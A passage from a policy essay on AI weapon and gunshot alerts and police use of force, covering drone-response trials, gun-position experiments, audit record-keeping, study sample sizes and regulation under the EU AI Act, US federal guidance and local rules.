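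A drone is the best example of a machine that could reduce force. It can show officers, before anyone approaches, that a reported gunman is a teenager eating chips. At Kenwood, the students were outdoors and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal reported the alert. A drone might have given the police several minutes of video showing four boys waiting for a lift.

The best figures so far come from Montgomery County, Maryland, where the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran what his university calls the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. Police sent drones to 652 calls from December 2025 to April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports a median response time of 4.6 minutes for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When both went, the drone arrived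 first 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, the drone's pilot decided that no officer needed to go.

The pilots can respond this quickly partly because they listen to 911 calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed the call. They can also phone the caller with questions, which would be impossible after a microphone alert.

Police and vendors claim that drones can help prevent force by showing officers a scene before they arrive. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, told WTOP's *'2026 difference maker'* (2026) that a drone's video had allowed officers to downgrade their response to a call. They argued that an early view can prevent force against a person in a mental health crisis whose behaviour a caller has described wrongly. Drones there took an average of 83 seconds to arrive in the first 100 missions. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*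 also says that an advance look makes a "force confrontation" less likely. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of how often officers used force.

The drone maker Skydio reports that police in Lakewood, Colorado, cleared 38% of their drone calls without sending a patrol, twice the share in Montgomery County. The two departments may send drones to different kinds of call, and a vendor is likely to publicise its best customers. Skydio also credits the programme with 59 arrests from 590 flights over 11 weeks. These may be a success, as Skydio presents them, but police most often use force when making arrests.

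Drones could therefore leave the number of encounters unchanged. In the first section's example, officers responded to 1,000 alerts and encountered someone 20% of the time, or 200 times. If drone pilots call off 19.5% of these responses, 805 remain. But a drone can also follow someone who would have been gone by the time officers arrived. If that raises the chance of an encounter to 25%, there are still about 201 encounters. Pilots will also mostly call off responses where they see nobody, which would have led to few encounters anyway.

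The total force used would then depend on what happens in each encounter. Officers who know where a man is and what he is holding can keep their distance, take cover and talk. But a drone pilot who says "he's got something in his hand" may do as much harm as the dispatcher's message in Taylor's first experiment. A drone's camera may not show whether a small dark object is a phone, and it can't see into a school building.

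The first report on the Montgomery County trial gives no results for force. Mourtgos lists the effect on force among the questions his further research should answer, and he expected to publish a second study, from a large city, in the summer of 2026. *Trial Phoenix* is a registered plan to send drones to randomly selected lower-priority calls in San Francisco between April and September 2026, but its stated aim is to measure service, and such calls probably involve little force. Police departments are starting drone programmes without waiting for the results. Tucson, Arizona, launched one in December 2026 and expects its drones to arrive within two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

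Drones also increase surveillance. If police sent a drone to every gunshot alert, the drones would fly most often over the neighbourhoods with the most microphones. Montgomery County publishes its drones' flight paths, does not use face recognition on them and has promised not to use them for patrol. MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, names public acceptance as one of the main challenges for such programmes.

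### Where the officer's gun is pointing

If every earlier check fails, an officer can still reduce the risk of a mistaken shooting by pointing the gun lower. Taylor (2021) tested this in a separate simulator experiment with 313 officers, reported in *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*. Some officers aimed at a person, while others held the muzzle in one of two lower positions. The person then quickly pulled out a gun or a phone.

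Of the officers who were aiming, 64% shot the person with the phone, compared with 30% of those in the "low ready" position, with the muzzle at about navel level, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020). When the object was a gun, all the officers fired, Police1 reports. They took an average of 0.51 seconds to fire from the aimed position and 0.62 seconds from low ready. From a third position between the two, they took 0.55 seconds, according to American Cop.

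Lowering the gun therefore prevented about half of the mistaken shootings and added 0.11 seconds, less than half the time it takes to pull a trigger. If Taylor divided the officers evenly, only about 50 in each gun position saw the phone, so the 34-point gap in mistaken shootings could be about 18 points larger or smaller. The gap is about as large as the increase in mistaken shootings that a false gun message caused in his dispatch experiment. Nobody has tested the two together, so it is unclear whether lowering the gun would cancel out the effect of a false alert.

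Taylor cites Los Angeles police figures showing that officers wrongly believed they faced a deadly threat in 30 of 211 shootings between 2013 and 2017. He also describes the fatal police shooting of Alfred Olango in El Cajon, California, in 2016. An officer was already aiming at Olango, who had a hand in his pocket, when Olango pulled out a vaping device and pointed it.

Some officers will object that they have no time to spare. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues had officers face a suspect who was holding a gun pointed at the ground. According to Police1's account of the experiment, even an officer who was aiming and ready probably could not fire before the suspect did. But that suspect's gun was visible, while Taylor recommends the lower position for people whose hands are out of sight, as is common after an alert that may be false. Against a real attacker,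 the additional 0.11 seconds could still, on rare occasions, get an officer killed.

### When the gun is real

The most serious objection to checking alerts is that people may die while somebody looks at a picture. A rough comparison shows when this objection holds. Suppose a large group of schools produces 10,000 camera alerts over several years. Every figure is an assumption:

- 400 alerts show a real gun, and one of those is the start of an attack, in which each minute of police delay costs half a life on average.
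- Officers who respond to a false alert hold someone at gunpoint 10% of the time, and one in 2,000 of those encounters ends with an innocent person's death.
- A review takes two minutes. It cancels 95% of false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of real ones. A mistaken cancellation delays the police by five minutes.

| Procedure | False alerts that end at gunpoint | Expected deaths from police mistakes | Expected deaths from delay |
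|---|---|---|---|
| Send officers at once, with no review | 960 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Review first, then send officers | 48 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Send officers at once and review on the way | 48 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

On these figures, the objection is right about the second procedure, because making officers wait for the review leads to more deaths than it prevents. It does spare more than 900 people or groups from facing a drawn gun. But officers can start driving during the review. If the drive takes longer than two minutes, reviewers can finish before the officers arrive, and police reach a real gun just as fast as before.

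The third procedure fails if officers cannot be recalled. If one cancellation in five does not reach them, the number of false alerts that end at gunpoint rises from 48 to about 230. Officers would also set out for 9,120 alerts that reviewers then cancel. At two minutes each, that uses about 300 hours of patrol time, not counting the drive back.

Whether review saves lives overall also depends on how common attacks are. If there were four or more attacks in 10,000 alerts instead of one, the reviewers' mistaken cancellations would cause more deaths than the review prevented, even with officers already on the way. In that case, reviewers could limit cancellations to alerts where they can say what the object is, and leave doubtful cases to officers who know that nobody has confirmed a gun.

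Gunshot alerts are different because the shooting has usually stopped before the police arrive, but a victim may be bleeding. The police therefore have a strong reason to send help at once, but much less reason to stop the first person they see. On the way, officers could ask what callers have reported and what cameras or a drone have shown.

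## What audits must record, and what the law requires

A city can find out whether these checks work only if it can trace each alert from the sensor to what officers did at the scene. Much of the information already exists, but it is in separate places. The vendor has the recording, the dispatch centre has the message, and the police have the stop reports and video.

### The record of one alert

| What to record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
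|---|---|
| The sound or image that the software flagged | Could a careful reviewer have seen that there was no threat? |
| Score, threshold and software version | Did an update or a lower threshold cause more false alerts? |
| Each reviewer's decision and its time | Did the software or a person make the mistake? |
| The exact text each recipient saw, and when they opened it | What did the officers expect to find? |
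| Every change and cancellation | Did officers act on an alert that someone had already cancelled? |
| Officers' actions, including stops, handcuffing and pointed weapons | How far did the response escalate? |
| A reference to the body-camera video | Is the written account correct? |
| What officers found, and how they searched | Was the alert true? |

All of these entries need the same reference number. Chicago's inspectors found no outcome for a sixth of alerts, and 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter had event numbers that matched no alert. Anyone who reports an alert to police by telephone also has to pass on the number. At Kenwood, the principal's report reached the precinct as a new incident, so a search for police responses to Omnilert alerts might miss the response in which officers handcuffed students.

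An audit needs to record both when the system sent a message and when someone opened it. Kenwood's principal apparently received the cancellation well before noticing it, and a log showing only when messages were sent would make the principal seem to have ignored it. The audit also needs the radio recording, because officers may not realise that a message influenced them, as in Taylor's dispatch experiment.

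Vendors should also keep a random sample of the detections that their reviewers dismissed. Auditors who see only published alerts can count false alerts but not the real guns that reviewers dismissed.

When officers record "nothing found", they may have searched for an hour or only driven past. SoundThinking argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024), which compares six cities. The recording is evidence that independent experts could listen to. But an audit that accepted each alert as proof of gunfire would count every alert as correct.

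Such detailed records also threaten privacy, since they would include images and names of people who had done nothing wrong. If patrol officers could search the records, they might suspect someone because of an old false alert. A department could give auditors access to the full records and keep them out of the databases that officers use on patrol.

### Four measures, and how they can mislead

With these records, an audit can calculate:

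- the share of alerts that are true
- stops per 1,000 alerts
- uses of force per 1,000 alerts
- force per encounter, which is the share of people officers met who then faced force.

Auditors should count people as well as incidents. Chicago police recorded a stop after 21 of every 1,000 alerts, but they stopped 35 people per 1,000 alerts. Auditors should also count gun pointing separately, because some agencies classify it as a use of force and others don't.

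The measures can point in different directions. In this invented example, two areas each have 20,000 residents, and the figures cover five years:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| People stopped | 300 | 60 |
| People who faced force | 15 | 5 |
| Force per 1,000 alerts | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Force per 100 people stopped | 5 | 8.3 |
| Force per 10,000 residents | 7.5 | 2.5 |

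An alert in Area B is more likely to end in force, perhaps because of how officers behave there. But residents of Area A face three times as much force, because microphone alerts bring police there five times as often. A city that published only force per 1,000 alerts would not show that residents of Area A face more force.

Comparisons by race need a different denominator, because a gunshot alert does not identify a person whose race an auditor could record. Dividing by the number of people stopped can hide unequal treatment. Suppose officers stop ten white men and ten Black men who match a suspect's description, and use force on two of the white men and three of the Black men. They also stop 20 Black men just for being nearby, and use no force on them. Those needless stops lower the rate of force per stop for Black men from 30% to 10%, below the 20% rate for white men.

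An audit should therefore also report stops per resident of each race, the officers' grounds for each stop and how often they found a weapon. Stops per resident are an imperfect measure, since the people on a street at 2 a.m. may not have the same racial makeup as those who live there.

### Comparing alerts with 911 calls

A force rate after alerts means little without a comparison, and the natural one is with residents' calls about gunfire. A year-long trial in Durham, North Carolina, shows how hard it is to make this comparison fair. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice evaluated the trial, which began in late 2022. The Minneapolis auditors give its results as percentages, which work out roughly as follows:

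| How police learned of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter alert only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| Alert and 911 call | 217 | 96 | 44% |
| 911 call only | 405 | 113 | 28% |

The shares of alerts and calls that police confirmed depend on how an evaluator classifies the 217 incidents with both an alert and a call. Police confirmed 16% of alerts and 28% of calls if these incidents count as alerts, but 9% of alerts and 34% of calls if they count as calls. An audit should separate incidents with only an alert, only a call, and both.

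The incidents also differed in danger. Someone was wounded or killed in 52 incidents in the trial area. Residents called 911 about 50 of them, and ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26, partly because it covers only outdoor gunfire. About 8% of the incidents with a call had a victim, compared with 2.5% of those with an alert. If officers used more force after calls, it might be because they more often arrived at a real shooting.

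Differences like this, which affect the outcome but are not caused by the alert, are called confounders. Other confounders include the neighbourhood, the hour and the number of officers on duty. An evaluator can reduce their influence by comparing alerts with calls from the same streets at the same time of night. Adjusting for people's decisions to call is harder, because residents may ignore one distant bang but report a gunfight nearby.

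The comparison should keep differences that the alerts cause. If alerts bring officers to the scene sooner, officers may meet more people and use more force. An evaluator who compares only responses with equal arrival times, or adjusts for whether officers met anyone, would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Alerts can also increase the total use of force by sending police out more often, even if the rate of force per response stays the same. In Durham, alerts led to an additional 2.3 police deployments a day in the trial area, seven more incidents with an arrest (an increase of 32%), and 71 more in which police collected evidence. The main findings from Durham do not cover force. When Minneapolis council members asked for ways to evaluate their own system, they listed arrests, evidence, response times and calls to 911, but not force.

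### How many responses a study needs

Force is rare enough that even a large city may need months or years of data. Suppose officers use force in one of every 1,000 responses to calls, and researchers want to know whether alerts double that rate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, a standard formula gives the number of responses needed in each group:

responses = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

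The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the middle part is 0.002995 and the last part is 0.000001, so the study needs about 23,500 responses in each group. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 uses of force in one group and 47 in the other.

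Chicago had alerts often enough to reach 23,500 in about eight months. New York would need just over two years at its June 2023 rate, and the Durham trial would have had to run for more than 22 years. Each city would also need the same number of comparable calls.

The number depends heavily on the size of the difference and on how common the outcome is:

| Rates to tell apart, per 1,000 responses | Responses needed in each group |
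|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 78,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 23,500 |
| 10 and 15 | 7,700 |
| 10 and 20 | 2,300 |

If officers point guns ten times as often as they use other force, a medium-sized city could detect a doubling in how often they point guns fairly quickly. Departments therefore have a practical reason to record every time an officer points a gun, even if they do not classify it as force.

Studying only stops would not shorten a study much. If 2% of responses lead to a stop, and all force happens during stops, then one use of force per 1,000 responses means force in 5% of stops. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 stops in each group, and officers would need to make about 21,600 responses per group to produce them. However, researchers could watch the video of 860 stops much more easily than that of 47,000 responses.

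Poor records can hide an effect that a study is large enough to find. If alerts double the rate of force, but half the force reports after alerts lack the reference number, the rates with and without alerts will look the same.

### What other study designs can add

Researchers could study force as they studied response times in Chicago, by comparing districts that have detectors with districts still waiting for them. Suppose that force in a district rises from 40 incidents a year to 46 after it gets detectors, while force in a waiting district falls from 50 to 48. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the detectors added about eight incidents a year. This design counts all the force in a district, including force used during stops that officers make weeks later because of an area's history of alerts. A comparison of individual responses would miss those stops.

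With numbers this small, chance could easily produce a difference of eight, so the design needs many districts or several years. The districts may also change in other ways, as Chicago's did when the city opened its intelligence centres. A city could avoid much of this problem by choosing at random which eligible district gets the detectors next.

A different experiment could test the wording of alerts. For each alert, the dispatch system would randomly choose between two accurate wordings, such as "camera alert for a gun" and "camera alert for a gun, not confirmed". The dispatcher would have to read out the chosen words exactly. On average, the two groups would have the same mix of streets, hours and real threats, so a large enough difference in how often officers pointed their guns would be due to the wording. Both groups would receive alerts, which makes the experiment easier to defend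 ethically.

Such an experiment needs more responses if each officer always gets the same wording, because some officers draw their guns more readily than others. If each officer responds to 50 alerts, and differences between officers account for 1% of the variation in outcomes, the experiment needs about 50% more responses. Choosing the wording separately for each alert avoids most of this increase.

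Case reviews can show how an alert led to force, which statistics can't. A reviewer could trace every alert that ended in force and find where a doubt was dropped or a cancellation went unread. Reviewing similar alerts that ended peacefully would help to show whether that failure mattered. Reviewers should first judge each stop by what the officers knew at the time, before learning what the person was carrying. Otherwise, a weak reason for a stop will look stronger if the person had a gun, and a strong reason will look weaker if the person had only a bag of chips.

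### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would require parts of such a record, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include face recognition that identifies people at a distance, software that helps police assess a person's risk of offending, and software that ranks emergency calls or prioritizes police dispatch.

High-risk systems must log events automatically. For face recognition, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which image produced a match and who checked the result. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. The people overseeing any high-risk system must be able to override it, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

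Organisations that use a system, which the act calls deployers, must choose competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents immediately, according to Blue Note Logic's guide to the act. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's official online text, exempts police forces' "sensitive operational data" from this reporting duty. That exception could hide much of what an outside investigator would need. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after officers handcuffed them. By then, a school that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them.

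Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary. A private shop with face recognition generally does not have to, though the rules on logs and oversight would apply to its guards.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of a product model, so a shop could buy another unit of an old, unchanged system in 2028 and still be exempt.

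Most gun alerts sent to police may never come under these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list of high-risk uses, and their examples place gunshot detectors, weapon detectors, number-plate readers and forecasts about places outside the law enforcement category. The examples also exclude software that looks for a fighting stance or a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon. The Commission reasons that these systems detect sounds, objects, vehicles or movements and do not identify or profile a person.

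That distinction makes sense for protecting privacy but not for regulating the use of force, because a weapon detector's alert can lead police to send armed officers to Taki Allen even if the detector does not identify him. However, the guidelines are only a draft, and a detector that also sets the priority of a police response might fall under the rules on emergency dispatch.

Providers and deployers of any AI system in the EU, including a school's weapon detector, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

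Since February 2025, the act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use a system that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. One of the European Commission's examples of a permitted but high-risk use is a score for the chance that a detained young suspect will reoffend. A list like Chicago's, which scored everyone with a recent arrest, would be a harder case, because an arrest is a verifiable fact but an arrest for speeding, for example, has little connection to gun violence.

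### The US federal memorandum

US federal agencies have stricter rules for weapon detectors. The White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), presumes AI is "high-impact" if federal law enforcement uses it to detect weapons or violent activity, forecast crime, assess individuals' risk, identify people from their faces or track vehicles over time. "Violent activity" probably includes gunfire. The presumption applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action.

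Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and prepare an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies must then monitor the system for harm, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code must still test the product, for example by giving the vendor its own data and examining the results. The school district that had officers walk past its cameras with guns ran a similar test.

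Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them if compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilot programs are exempt. An agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact, perhaps by arguing that officers acted mainly on what they saw rather than on the alert. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver, to the extent the law allows.

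Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

The memorandum covers federal police forces such as the United States Park Police, but not city police, public schools or private guards. It excludes intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and creates no rights for the public. Agencies must monitor for civil rights violations, which could include monitoring uses of force, but the memorandum does not require them to count those uses.

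### State, city and UK rules

No US federal law appears to require local police to link records of AI alerts to records of force. The FBI collects national figures on serious force, but local departments take part voluntarily, and the figures leave out most incidents in which officers only point a gun.

Some state laws cover either the use of an AI system or the police stop that may follow. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when state and local agencies use face recognition for high-impact decisions. California requires officers to record every stop, including the person's perceived race, whether the officer pointed a gun and whether the stop began with a call for service. If officers also recorded the reference number of any AI alert, auditors would have much of the record they need.

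When police in California use AI to draft a report, they must keep the first draft and a record of who used the software and which video or audio it drew on. A similar rule for AI threat alerts would preserve their original wording.

Cities mostly regulate the decision to buy a system. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, departments must publish a report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before they use it. New York's police must publish a policy for each surveillance tool that covers its possible effects on different groups. In Portland, Oregon, a community oversight group supported ShotSpotter in 2022 on 13 conditions, including training on bias, public data and a contractual right to end the service. None of the conditions mentioned counting uses of force. City staff warned separately that officers might presume that people near an alert were armed, and stop more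 of them. The mayor dropped the plan in 2023.

A court settlement can set more specific requirements. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face recognition match, the city agreed in 2024 to review past cases in which officers had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The review links face recognition matches to one kind of coercion, arrest, but it covers only one department.

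Few rules are specific to schools and guards. New York State has banned face recognition in schools since 2023. Illinois requires companies to get a person's written consent before scanning their face. The Rite Aid order binds only that company.

UK police come closer to recording both the alert and the force that follows. They must log who consulted or disclosed personal data in their automated systems, and when. Police in England and Wales also record each use of force, including handcuffing and aiming a firearm, along with the person's perceived ethnicity. But a gunshot alert may contain no personal data, so the logging rule may not cover it, and the use-of-force form does not have to name the alert that brought the officers. Police must also consider equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software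 was biased. State schools have the same duty.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Closest duty to linking alerts with force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems, mostly from December 2027 | Logs of face matches and who checked them |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Monitoring for harm to civil rights |
| California's law on stops | State and local police | Records of pointed guns and calls for service |
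| Cambridge's ordinance | City departments | Public report before approval |
| UK police rules | Police forces | Data logs and separate force records |

None of these rules requires anyone to report how often alerts lead to force.

### Whether human oversight makes flawed tools acceptable

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this can do more harm than good. Of the 41 laws, proposals and policy documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

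Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and often don't notice how an algorithm has changed their priorities. Explanations and training do not reliably help. The task is also odd, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it.

Green concludes from this that requiring human oversight makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt, and moves the blame from those who chose the tool to whoever was using it. Detroit's police chief said of the wrongful arrest, "What failed was a horrible investigation". Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility, because they chose to use a system with known errors.

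The software's defenders at Kenwood said it only has to raise alerts for people to check. By that standard, no false alert can count as a failure.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first have to show that the tool suits the decision and does not violate basic rights, and then test how people use it, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the result. For a school's weapon detector, this would mean testing the cameras, reviewers, principals and dispatchers together and publishing how many false alerts reached armed officers.

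The evidence on threat alerts supports a more favourable view of reviewers than Green's. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot check by looking more closely. A reviewer with a clear picture can see that an object is a bag of chips, as the staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert did. Without Omnilert's own reviewers, the school district would also have received far more false alerts. Green would keep human oversight, but he objects to treating it as sufficient without evidence.

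Newer rules also address part of Green's criticism. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system can still be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines even if a human is involved. The same is true under M-25-21, and both sets of rules require testing as well as oversight. But neither clearly requires an agency to test the reviewer and the software together, which Green considers essential. A detector could pass a test on its own and still lead to needless armed responses because reviewers forward every doubtful image.

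Public approval also has weaknesses. Councillors may know less about false alerts than the vendor does, and their vote can legitimise a flawed tool, as a human reviewer can. Green also argues that some tools would be unjust even with perfect oversight because they expand surveillance, and measuring error rates cannot settle that disagreement. But when Durham's council voted, it had a year of local results, including the additional arrests, the evidence collected and the shootings the microphones missed. It could not weigh how often the additional responses had ended with officers handcuffing someone or pointing a gun at them, because the evaluation's main findings did not include that.
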